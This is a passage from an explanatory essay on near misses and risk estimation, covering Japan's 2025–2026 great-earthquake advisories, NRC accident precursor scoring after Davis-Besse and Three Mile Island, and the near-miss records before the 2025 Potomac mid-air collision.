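The worst case is much less likely than the advisories' 1%. The government estimates that a magnitude 9 earthquake on the Japan Trench, late on a winter night, could kill 199,000 people, and one on the Kuril Trench 100,000. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, an earthquake of magnitude 9 or more is about a sixteenth as likely as one of magnitude 7.8 or more, so the chance of a magnitude 9 earthquake during an advisory week is roughly 0.08%, or 1 in 1,300.

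### What a worldwide average leaves out

Changing what goes into the count changes the answer a good deal:

| First earthquakes counted | Followed within a week by Mw 7.8 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, Mw 7.0 or more, 1904–2021 | 19 of 1,529 | 1.2% |
| Worldwide, Mw 7.0 to below 8.0, 1904–2017 | 10 of 1,373 | 0.7% |
| Japan and Kuril trenches, 1904–2017 | 5 of 125 | 4.0% |
| Worldwide, second earthquake within 50 km, 1904–2014 (used for Nankai) | 6 of 1,437 | 0.4% |

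The official 1.2% includes cases in which the first earthquake was itself a great one. These made up only 104 of the 1,477 earthquakes in the 1904–2017 catalogue but seven of the 17 successes. Excluding them lowers the rate to 0.7%, which is a fairer worldwide figure for the two northern advisories because both followed earthquakes of Mw 7.4.

The radius also affects the rate, and it is ten times as large in the northern count as in the Nankai one. This probably explains most of the difference between 1 in 240 for Nankai and 1 in 80 for the north. People could easily mistake that for a difference between the two coasts.

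The northern trenches' own record, however, shows a higher rate than the worldwide one. Great earthquakes followed 5 of 125 earthquakes there, or 1 in 25, including the great earthquakes of 2011 and 1963. In 1963, an Mw 8.5 earthquake off the Kuril island of Etorofu came 18 hours after an Mw 7.0. At the worldwide rate, 125 earthquakes would produce one or two such cases on average, and the chance of five or more would be only about 2%. So these trenches may really be more prone to such pairs.

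On their own, five cases are compatible with a true chance anywhere from about 1% to 9%. They may not all be independent, because two moderate earthquakes in one sequence can both count as coming before the same great one. People also look at this trench partly because of what happened there in 2011, and among the world's many trenches one or two will have a high count by luck. The chance is probably between 1% and 4%. JMA's text for both advisories gave only the worldwide count, with 2011 and 1963 as examples. Keeping a bag by the bed is worth doing at 1% or 4%, but a 4% chance would strengthen the case for someone in a low-lying house to spend the week with relatives inland.

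As at Nankai, the worldwide count does not account for how long the fault has been quiet. Sand and mud left by past tsunamis indicate that the largest ones reached this coast every 300 to 400 years, most recently in the seventeenth century. The government describes the next as imminent.

The count also doesn't reflect recent activity. Earthquakes off Aomori, Iwate and Miyagi became markedly more frequent from November 2025, according to JMA data in Nippon.com's *Earthquake Advisory*. Whether that raised the danger in April depends on what caused the sequence. The December earthquake added less than a hundredth as much to the risk in the week after 20 April as the April earthquake did, according to the aftershock equation used for California. But if slow slip caused the whole sequence, the risk could have stayed high between the two advisories, and a count of what happened after isolated earthquakes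 elsewhere would miss it.

### December 2025 to June 2026

The first advisory followed an earthquake off eastern Aomori at 23:15 on 8 December 2025. Its magnitude was 7.5 on JMA's usual scale and 7.4 on the moment scale, and shaking reached intensity upper 6. JMA issued the advisory at 02:00 the next morning, and it ended at midnight a week later without a great earthquake having occurred.

The second earthquake, off Sanriku at 16:52 on 20 April 2026, had a magnitude of 7.7 (Mw 7.4). JMA warned of a tsunami of up to 3 m, and more than 180,000 people received evacuation orders. *Tsunami advisory lifted after Japan earthquake but warnings issued* (Kent and Asada, 2026) reports that the highest wave was 0.8 m, at the port of Kuji, and gives an early count of two injuries. The advisory came at 19:30, so people who had just been told to leave the coast because of one earthquake now had to understand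 a much weaker message about a possible later one. According to Mynavi News's *三陸沖M7.7の地震で「後発地震注意情報」 1週間、巨大地震に警戒* (2026), a Cabinet Office official also asked the public not to spread false predictions or buy more food than they needed.

The week again passed without a great earthquake. The next large earthquake struck off Iwate two months later, on 25 June. It measured 7.2 on JMA's usual scale, and many people must have expected a third advisory, but its moment magnitude of 6.8 did not meet the trigger. JMA announced this less than three hours later in *令和８年６月25日07時30分頃の岩手県沖の地震に伴う北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報に係る調査結果について* (2026).

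In the town of Hashikami, in Aomori, shaking reached upper 6 in the June earthquake, compared with upper 5 in April. Across the region, the June earthquake injured 17 people and damaged 53 homes, according to JMA's *2026年６月25日 岩手県沖の地震（2025年11月以降の三陸沖から岩手県沖にかけての地震活動）* (2026). Only the April earthquake led to an advisory, because the advisory is about the chance of a great earthquake, which depends on the size of the first one and not on how hard it shook a particular town.

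JMA warns of the more local danger with a one-week notice, which it revised after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquakes. *令和８年６月25日07時30分頃の岩手県沖の地震について* (2026) records that JMA issued this notice fifteen minutes after the June earthquake, warning of possible shaking of up to upper 6. A magnitude 6.1 earthquake followed on 28 June, with shaking of lower 5. JMA (2026) places the June earthquake at the north-western edge of an area of activity that had been spreading since November.

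### The survey in Rikuzentakata

Rikuzentakata is a city on the Iwate coast that the 2011 tsunami devastated. After each advisory, its government surveyed residents about what they had known and done. Kanno (2026), in *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表*, reports the results of the second survey. The city selected 1,000 adults, using quotas to match the population's age structure, and took replies by post and online from 10 to 30 June 2026. About 470 people (47.2%) replied.

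Before the April advisory, 57.5% of respondents had known of the notice by name, up from 39% in the survey after the December advisory. About 92% said they understood its meaning at least a little, and 78% knew that it covered their city. These figures are high compared with the 30% who, after August 2024, knew the Nankai notices well, although the questions were different. Only 40% knew that the 2011 foreshock had led to the creation of the advisory, even though nearly everyone over 20 in the city remembers the disaster that followed.

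Respondents could choose several answers about what they did that week:

| Action during the April advisory | Share |
|---|---|
| Checked emergency food and other supplies | 34% |
| Checked evacuation sites and routes | 30% |
| Checked how to contact family | 28% |
| Stayed ready to leave at once | 25% |
| Nothing in particular | 31% |

Only a quarter stayed ready to leave, which is the measure most specific to the advisory because people should take the others anyway. City officials suggested that a week was too short for most people to do more than the easy things. The city opened a shelter for anyone who preferred not to stay at home. Although 83% of respondents thought such a shelter necessary, only six people from five households used it on the first night.

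Even so, 90% wanted the advisory to continue. This figure and the one for awareness are likely to be too high, because people who answer a survey about earthquake advisories probably care more about them than people who don't. If none of those who didn't reply had heard of the advisory, true awareness would be 27%. The June earthquake struck while the survey was open and may have influenced the later replies.

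Yoshio Nakamura, who heads the city's disaster management bureau, expects residents to get used to advisories after which nothing happens. He is watching to see whether they get into the habit of checking their preparations each time or of assuming that they needn't do anything. The survey cannot yet show which, because Kanno gives the December figure for awareness but not for action. A fall over several advisories in the share of people who stay ready to leave would be evidence that residents are coming to assume they needn't act.

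### Two uneventful weeks

If the chance of a great earthquake after each advisory is 1%, the chance that nothing happens after two of them is

0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98

or 98%. If the chance is 4%, as the trenches' own record suggests, it is still 92%. Two quiet weeks therefore give almost no reason to doubt the advisory, and they cannot help to decide between 1% and 4% either. It would take nearly a hundred advisories in a row without a great earthquake to favour 1% over 4% by twenty to one.

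Earthquakes met the trigger for an advisory 49 times between 1904 and 2017, or once every 2.3 years on average. At that rate, with a 1% chance each time, it would take about 160 years to reach even odds that at least one advisory had been followed by a great earthquake within the week. Most people on this coast will live their whole lives without seeing that happen.

The panel foresaw this. In Japanese, a warning that comes to nothing is called a *karaburi*, the word for a swing and a miss in baseball. The panel wanted people to treat an uneventful advisory instead as a *suburi*, a practice swing, for an earthquake that will come one day. It also worried that repeating the same words every time would turn them into a formality and make them lose their effect.

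The advisories are useful as practice only if people act on them. The panel estimates in its slides that prompt evacuation would cut tsunami deaths in the worst Japan Trench earthquake from about 199,000 to 47,000, a difference of 152,000. With a 0.08% chance of such an earthquake, an advisory that got everyone to evacuate promptly instead of slowly would save about 120 lives on average. No advisory could have so large an effect, but one with a hundredth of it would still save about one life on average and cause a week of fairly minor inconvenience. Any lasting improvement in preparedness would add to the benefit.

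Officials could issue fewer uneventful advisories by raising the trigger to Mw 8.0. In the worldwide record up to 2017, that would have removed 93% of the advisories and raised the success rate to nearly 7%. But it would have missed 10 of the 17 great earthquakes, including the one in 2011.

### The magnitude 9.9 alert

At 12:40 on 16 October 2026, JMA sent an earthquake early warning to an area stretching from Hokkaido to central Honshu. These automatic alerts go to people who are about to feel strong shaking. In June, the system sent one 4.7 seconds after instruments first detected the Iwate earthquake. In October, it placed an earthquake in the Kuril Islands and calculated a magnitude of 9.9, larger than any ever recorded. JMA said the same day, in *令和８年10月16日12時40分に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2026), that this was an overestimate and that it was investigating the cause.

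This was a false alarm in the full sense, since the alert stated something untrue. JMA could establish that within minutes, and engineers can look for the fault and correct it, whereas an uneventful advisory leaves them no fault to find. The tsunami warning of 20 April falls between these two cases. There was a tsunami, but it was far below the 3 m in the warning, and JMA had to estimate its height before it reached the coast.

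The distinction may be less clear to the public, because the same agency issues all of these messages. Someone who ran outside after a false warning of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake may pay less attention to the next advisory.

### Does crying wolf wear people out?

Much of the research on this question concerns tornado warnings in the United States, most of which turn out to be false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false, even after allowing for differences such as tornado strength. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths.

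This fits the idea that people stop listening, but the study measured casualties, not what people thought or did. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked residents directly. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter. But people's impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the actual rate in their county, so they seem unlikely to have been reacting consciously to that rate. They also disagreed widely about what counts as a false alarm.

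Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states. The actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people would take shelter, and those who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to do so. The surveys relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, which are weaker evidence than deaths. But counties with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that a study of casualties cannot fully adjust for. The effect is probably real in some places, but nobody has shown that it is large everywhere.

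*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) is closer to the Japanese case because it tested the effect of telling people probabilities. Participants decided whether to treat roads against ice, with advice from a forecasting system. They trusted the advice less when it had often been wrong, though small changes in the error rate made little difference. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

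That favours publishing the 1%, provided people take it in. After a tornado warning, the tornado either arrives within the hour or does not, whereas a northern advisory states a chance that stays small all week. But in the Nankai surveys, many people thought an advisory meant at least an even chance of a great earthquake. Anyone who believes that will see a quiet week as a false alarm, whatever JMA said. After the next advisory, researchers could measure the difference by asking people on the coast that received October's false alert whether they remember it, what probability they think JMA has given, and whether they are sleeping with an emergency bag by the bed.

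## Nuclear plants: calculating how close an incident came to core damage

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at Davis-Besse, a new nuclear plant in Ohio, cut off the water to a steam generator, which carries heat away from the reactor. The reactor's cooling water grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve should then have closed, but a relay was missing from its control circuit and coolant kept escaping. After about twenty minutes the operators realised what was happening and shut the block valve, a second valve in the same pipe. The reactor had been running at only about 9% of full power, and the core was not damaged.

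The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, began almost exactly like this, as Derivan (2014) recounts in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*. He had been the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse on the night of the earlier incident. The reactor at Three Mile Island was nearly identical, but it was running close to full power, its relief valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

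The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) knew about the first event, because the utility had reported the stuck valve and the agency had put out an early notice, *Loss of Reactor Coolant Pressure*. The Davis-Besse operators had cut back the emergency cooling water because a gauge made the system look too full. In early 1978, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, warned the company that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that no new instructions had reached operators, and the crew there made the same mistake. The plant's safety analysis could not have corrected the crew. According to the American Nuclear Society, it left out very small leaks, and a stuck relief valve affects the plant very differently from the larger breaks it did cover.

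In September 1978 a panel reviewing the NRC's risk studies recommended that the agency analyse precursors as they occurred. The NRC ordered this analysis on 7 June 1979, ten weeks after the Three Mile Island accident.

### Scoring one incident

Japan's forecasters can count what followed 1,529 earlier earthquakes, but American nuclear analysts had only one severe accident, so they had to build their probabilities from smaller failures that happen often enough to measure. The resulting Accident Sequence Precursor program gives each serious incident a conditional core damage probability, which is the calculated chance that the incident would have gone on to damage the core.

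The program starts from the reports that plants must send the NRC whenever a safety system fails or the plant departs from the terms of its licence. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes compliance as virtually absolute, because the NRC has resident inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe. Such compliance is a great advantage over the voluntary reporting described in the first section.

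Analysts then place the incident on an event tree, a diagram that begins with something going wrong, such as a loss of feedwater, and splits at each safety system into a branch where the system works and one where it fails. Some paths through the tree end in core damage. If a system failed in the incident, the analysts set its failure probability to 1, and they leave the others at their usual values. They multiply the probabilities along each path to core damage and add up the results.

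Here is a single path for an incident like the one at Davis-Besse. The numbers are invented and the tree is much simpler than a real one:

| Barrier | Usual chance of failure | In this incident |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve closes again | 0.02 | 1 |
| Operators shut the block valve | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Emergency water keeps the core covered | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All three fail | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |

An ordinary loss of feedwater would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of damaging the core by this path. Once the relief valve has stuck, the chance is 1 in 2,000.

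The operators shut the block valve, but the analysts still give them a 5% chance of failing. If the analysts treated every success as certain, any incident that ended safely would score zero. The score therefore measures how much protection was left at the worst moment. It does not forecast the danger over the following week, since the danger from a stuck valve ends when someone shuts the block valve.

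The multiplication is only right if each figure is the chance of failure *given* everything that has already gone wrong. In this example, operators who have not noticed the open valve may also believe that the system is too full, as the crews at both plants did, and turn down the emergency water. If half of them would, the last figure is 0.5 instead of 0.01, and the chance of core damage is 1 in 40. A score that ignores this shared misunderstanding would be too low by a factor of fifty.

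Some precursors involve no incident at all. If a backup generator is broken for three months, nothing happens unless the plant loses its outside power during that time. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 30 years on average, and that without this generator the remaining equipment would fail to cope one time in 2,000. Over three months, a quarter of a year, the added risk is about

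(1/30) × (1/4) × (1/2,000) ≈ 0.000004

or 4 in a million.

### What counts as a precursor

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines a fault of this kind as a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million to the chance of core damage. The NRC calls it an important precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000, and includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress.

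When an incident disrupts the running of the plant, as a loss of power does, the threshold may be higher. The incident must then score at least as high as a permanent loss of both feedwater and the condenser would at that plant, with all the safety equipment working. This keeps routine shutdowns off the list, but it can also exclude an incident at one plant while including a lower-scoring one at another. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in a million and was not a precursor, because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million. In July a loss of outside power at South Texas scored 4 in a million and was a precursor.

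Davis-Besse had another incident in 2002. During a refuelling shutdown, workers found that leaking coolant had corroded a cavity almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The emergency pumps and the sump that supplies them also had defects. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Report on Fukushima Daiichi NPP Precursor Events* (2014) gives the resulting increase in risk as 6 in 1,000 per year, far above its threshold of 1 in 10,000 for selecting serious events.

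No safety system had failed when it was needed, and the plant had run without related trouble since the previous refuelling. The score is high because the analysts expected the lid to start leaking during the next period of operation, most likely within five months. If a leak within the year was close to certain, 0.6% is roughly the chance that the emergency cooling would not have been enough. Someone watching only for incidents would have recorded nothing until the lid gave way. The agency attributes the delay in finding the damage to the plant's organisation, which over a long period missed several chances to investigate a known problem.

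### Ten precursors in 2024

Hunter (2025) gives the results for 2024 in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*. The NRC released the edition for 2025 in June 2026. Plants submitted 165 reports, and analysts dismissed 141 of them at the first screening. Nine of the other 24 were precursors, and inspectors found a tenth on which the plant had not submitted a report. Five of the ten involved emergency diesel generators, and a sixth involved the ventilation of a generator room. The program scores each reactor separately, so one faulty generator part at Susquehanna, in Pennsylvania, counts as two precursors.

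There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten years since the program began. Hunter tested nine groups of precursors for trends and found only one trend, a decrease at boiling-water reactors, with a p-value of 0.05. With nine independent tests, the chance of at least one such result by luck is 37%, so that decrease is doubtful. Generator failures had no significant trend over the decade, although the 16 in the last three years equalled the highest three-year total on record.

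Hunter concludes from the lack of any increase in the rate of precursors that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are effective. The data are too sparse to support that conclusion. At about seven precursors a year, the rate would have to double over the decade to have an even chance of producing a statistically significant trend.

The number of precursors is also a poor measure of risk. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. One bad storm can add more risk than dozens of faulty generators, so a decade with 80 precursors could easily be safer than one with 70.

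### Adding the scores into an accident rate

If the scores are right, they can be added up to estimate how often accidents should happen:

accident rate ≈ sum of conditional core damage probabilities / reactor-years

A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. If a fleet runs for 1,000 reactor-years without an accident, but the scores of its incidents add up to 0.02, the estimated accident rate is 0.00002 per reactor-year, or one accident in 50,000 reactor-years.

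Minarick and Kukielka (1982) made the first estimate of this kind in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They searched about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 closely and selected 169 precursors. By summing the probabilities that these precursors would lead to severe core damage, they estimated a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one every two to six years.

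The high figure made the study controversial. About half of it came from Three Mile Island, which was counted as an accident that had actually happened. The other two major contributors were an instrument failure at Rancho Seco, in California, and a cable fire at Browns Ferry, in Alabama. According to the preface, the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

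The next study covered 1980 and 1981. It found 58 precursors, compared with 169 in the previous eleven years, but its estimate was only 0.16 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Even without Three Mile Island, the first estimate would be at least five times higher than the second. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures, all of which are plausible given the changes made after the accident. But two years without a very serious incident could also be luck, since just three events had dominated the estimate for the previous eleven.

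Critics objected that adding up the scores can count the same risk more than once. Suppose an accident happens only if a plant loses outside power while its single backup generator is out of service. Power fails once in 20 years on average, and the generator is out for about a week each year, or 2% of the time. (These numbers are invented too.) The true accident rate is

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 a year

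Over a very long record, the scores add up to three times the true accident rate, even though each score is correct. Losses of power with the generator working happen 0.05 times a year and score 0.02 each, which contributes about 0.001 a year. A week without the generator happens once a year and scores 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001. The accidents themselves score 1 each and contribute another 0.001 a year, bringing the total to 0.003.

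In this example the solution is to score only the losses of power, at 0.02 each, and to use the generator's outages as evidence for the 2%. Real event trees have many overlapping paths, so deciding which incidents to leave out is harder. Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson each proposed a different estimator to replace the simple sum. A Los Alamos paper, *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, compared all of them on the precursors of 1990 to 1993. Nobody knows the true accident rate for those years, so the comparison could show how far the estimates differed but not which was closest to it.

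The sum leaves out precursors that plants fail to report or analysts screen out, which lowers the estimate. The NRC's reports for 1984 to 1986 gave no accident rate and only sorted precursors by score. The agency still adds up the scores each year in an index of total risk, which it uses to compare years. If the overcounting stays about the same from year to year, it cancels out in that comparison. It doesn't cancel out in the absolute rate, which is therefore less trustworthy.

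### An accident missing from the tree

A more serious objection is that an event tree contains only the accidents somebody has thought of, and multiplying the chances of failure along its branches will not reveal any that are missing.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid, and its diesel generators started as intended. About 40 to 50 minutes later, the tsunami flooded the site and disabled the generators, many of the batteries and the pumps that supplied cooling water from the sea. Three reactors overheated and their cores were damaged. If an event tree assumes that two generators fail independently, each with a 1% chance, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. A flood that reaches both raises that chance to close to 1, and it can do this at several reactors at once.

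American precursor analysis had a weakness in how it treated storms and floods. Siu, Gifford and colleagues (2018) explain in *Qualitative PRA Insights from Operational Events* that the program considers what would have happened if more equipment had failed at random during an incident, but not if the storm or flood itself had been worse. In December 1982, rivers beside the Dresden plant in Illinois rose two feet above their previous record. A higher flood could have disabled the pumps that supply the plant with cooling water. In judging how close that incident came to core damage, the likelihood of a few more feet of water matters more than the likelihood of a pump breaking down without being flooded.

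Defenders reply that an incident the model cannot score can still expose a missing branch. Sattison argues that if analysts cannot place a noteworthy event on the tree, the tree may be inadequate. For years the program listed such events separately. In 1990 it had 28 scored precursors and 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information. By 1997 the second group was empty, which may reflect better models, stricter screening or both. Analysts have also added branches after incidents. The Browns Ferry fire of 1975 led to a method for calculating fire risk that is still in use.

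Fukushima partly supports this reply, because a smaller version of the accident had already happened. On 27 December 1999, a storm cut off power at the Blayais plant in France, while the tide, a storm surge and high waves sent water over its dyke. The flood disabled safety pumps at two reactors. Siu and colleagues estimated the conditional core damage probability at above 1 in 1,000, which would make the incident a significant precursor on the American scale. The IAEA's *Annex III of Technical Volume 2* records that the main lessons were shared internationally, and that a tsunami flooded the Madras plant in India five years after the Blayais flood.

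European operators strengthened their plants after Blayais. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) concludes that Japanese operators knew of the incident and that TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, could and should have done the same. But Blayais apparently had little influence on risk modellers until after 2011, so most models still lacked the branch more than a decade after the incident had exposed it.

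The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency searched the international database of incidents for events like those at Fukushima and selected five earlier ones, including Blayais, that together covered the main failures. The agency concludes that the reporting system had produced enough lessons to prevent such accidents, and that the difficulty was getting plants to apply them in time. This is partly hindsight, since the searchers knew which failures to look for among thousands of reports. However, the need to protect backup power from flooding at a plant on a coast exposed to tsunamis was clear without hindsight.

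The agency quotes a finding by Blandford and May that may explain the delay. After accidents and near-accidents, plants more often adopted changes that also improved efficiency, such as better operating procedures, than changes that cost money immediately to prevent an uncertain disaster, such as better flood protection. A high score can strengthen the case for spending that money, but Blayais would have scored high, and TEPCO still left its generators and batteries where the water could reach them.

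## Washington, January 2025: near misses recorded before a mid-air collision

At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, called it the country's deadliest since November 2001 (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). Helicopters and airliners had passed close to each other near this airport for years, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had records of thousands of these passes.

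### The collision

The jet was approaching from the south to land on runway 1, the main runway. The controller wanted more space between arrivals, so he asked the jet's crew to circle to the shorter runway 33, which aircraft approach from across the river. The helicopter was flying south along the east bank on Route 4, which passed under the approach to runway 33. One controller was handling both airliners and helicopters, although the tower had enough staff to divide the work.

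About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was 6.5 nautical miles away. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight, though he was probably watching a different aeroplane, and asked to keep clear of it by eye, which is known as visual separation. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's cockpit recording, so the crew may not have known that the jet was changing runways. Seventeen seconds before impact, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key as he spoke and blocked the words.

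The jet's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, gave a general traffic warning about 20 seconds before impact. TCAS can also issue instructions to climb or descend, but not below 900 feet on descent, to limit nuisance alarms. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

The maximum altitude on Route 4 was 200 feet. In its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB calculated that a helicopter at that height over the east bank would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33. Permitted errors in the helicopter's altimeter could total more than 100 feet. Anyone who compared the route with the approach path and the altimeter's tolerances could have found this flaw without any near-miss reports.

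### Who had the records

Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, described the various sources of data in testimony to Congress. These figures are from Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*:

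| Record | Events near the airport | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| FAA risk-screening software (ARIA) | 390 passes a month within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | Reviewers mainly checked compliance with rules |
| FAA radar analysis (PDARS) | 5.6 passes a month within 500 feet, on Routes 1 and 4 | The FAA did not use it to track close passes |
| TCAS instructions received on the ground | 15 a month within 10 nautical miles | Available to a national data-sharing programme, which did not actively monitor them |
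| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 from February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines, unions and the FAA reviewed reports |
| Army near-miss reports | None | None to review |

(The 85 voluntary reports are not the same set of events as the 85 closest passes.)

The risk-screening software sent FAA reviewers 874 reports about the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classified none as a near mid-air collision. They were looking mostly for broken rules, but visual separation has no minimum distance, so aircraft could pass very close to each other without breaking any.

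The TCAS records had a gap where the collision happened. The national data-sharing programme had identified some risk from helicopters near two bridges, but closer to the runway TCAS stopped issuing the instructions that analysts counted. It still gave general traffic warnings, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save them for analysis. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, required pilots to report TCAS instructions but not traffic warnings.

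Voluntary reports could have filled that gap. American airline pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and hazards through separate programmes designed to protect them from punishment. Committees of managers, union representatives and FAA officials review the reports, and the national programme combines data from many airlines after removing identifying details. The reports can include the reasons aircraft came close, which radar data don't show. Reports from around the airport described radio problems, controllers covering more than one position, and helicopters flying above their permitted altitude, all of which contributed to the collision.

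Army pilots hadn't filed any near-miss reports for the area, although they flew there routinely. Pilots elsewhere have said they don't report because it takes effort, could get them into trouble or seems unlikely to change anything. Army helicopter crews may also not have known about some events, because nobody routinely told operators when their helicopters had triggered alarms in airliners.

### Why the count was not a forecast

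The airport handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in the same 39 months, so there was one close pass within the wider limits for every 62 of them, and one within the narrower limits for every 11,000. But these averages include many flights that were never near Route 4. Only about 4% of arrivals used runway 33, and one Army pilot who had flown the route about 200 times had met traffic landing on that runway fewer than ten times. The rate for this particular danger should be based on the number of times a helicopter was on Route 4 while a jet was landing on runway 33.

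The count also needs a measure of how close each pass came to a collision, like the nuclear scores for reactor incidents. The radar records for Routes 1 and 4 between January 2018 and February 2025 contain 4,067 passes within 1,000 feet, including 348 within 500 feet. If aircraft passed each other at random, about a quarter of the passes within 1,000 feet would also be within 500 feet, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area. Only about a twelfth were that close, presumably because pilots and controllers were keeping the aircraft apart.

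Four more halvings reduce 500 feet to about 30, roughly the distance at which these aircraft would collide. If the number of passes continued to fall as steeply, the expected number of collisions would be

348 / 11.7⁴ ≈ 0.02

or one in about 280 years. (The monthly averages imply that the records cover about 62 months in all.) But pilots cannot avoid an aircraft they have not seen. If the last few hundred feet were a matter of chance, the expected number would be

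348 / 4⁴ ≈ 1.4

or one collision about every four years. The same records fit both estimates, so the count could not show which was nearer the truth.

Separating the two streams of traffic at this crossing could have been justified without a good forecast. Controllers already tended to hold helicopters north or south of the airport when a jet was landing on runway 33, but no written procedure required it. The NTSB analysed 523 flights on this part of Route 4 over 13 months. If 5% of them coincided with a landing on runway 33, a compulsory hold would have delayed about 25 flights a year. If each delay cost $1,000 and a collision cost $670 million, or $10 million for each death, the cost-loss rule from the first section would justify the hold if the annual chance of a collision at the crossing was above about 1 in 27,000. Applying ordinary radar separation to all helicopters near the airport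 would have been much more disruptive.

### The warnings from the tower

A military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013. In response, a working group of tower controllers proposed that the FAA move or remove this part of Route 4, and made further proposals in later years. Members recalled that senior managers did not explain why nothing changed. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term only for places on the ground.

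FAA rules required regional directors to review helicopter charts every year, but the agency could not produce records of those reviews for Washington. In 2023, the regional control centre asked for fewer arrivals per hour at the airport. Its manager told investigators that the request went no higher because it was "too political".

It is less clear whether the records alone should have made Washington stand out. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so it could not compare airports, and Washington is easier to pick out now that a collision has occurred there. But the controllers had identified the route, the location and a remedy before the collision, and FAA officials later acknowledged that they had missed the indicators of risk.

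### Findings and changes

The NTSB put the FAA's decisions first in its statement of probable cause. According to *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed routes and data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on visual separation. Other causes were the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's workload and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors.

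The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Two would make near misses easier to use as evidence. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, and that it promptly tell the operators of both aircraft when one occurs. It also recommended that the Army monitor flight data from its helicopters. Such monitoring could have revealed that about half of the flights on this part of Route 4 exceeded the maximum altitude at some point.

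In March 2025 the FAA removed the part of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. By January 2026 it had decided to remove all of Routes 4 and 6 and had adjusted other routes and zones to keep helicopters away from airliners. It also temporarily reduced the arrival rate and began limited use of a system for spacing arrivals.

Near misses continued after the collision. On 1 May 2025, a Black Hawk landing at the Pentagon came within 0.4 miles horizontally and 200 feet vertically of an airliner, according to Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*. Before the collision, hundreds of passes a month had fallen within the wider limits that this one also met.

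### When an escape looks like a success

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people interpret lucky escapes in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

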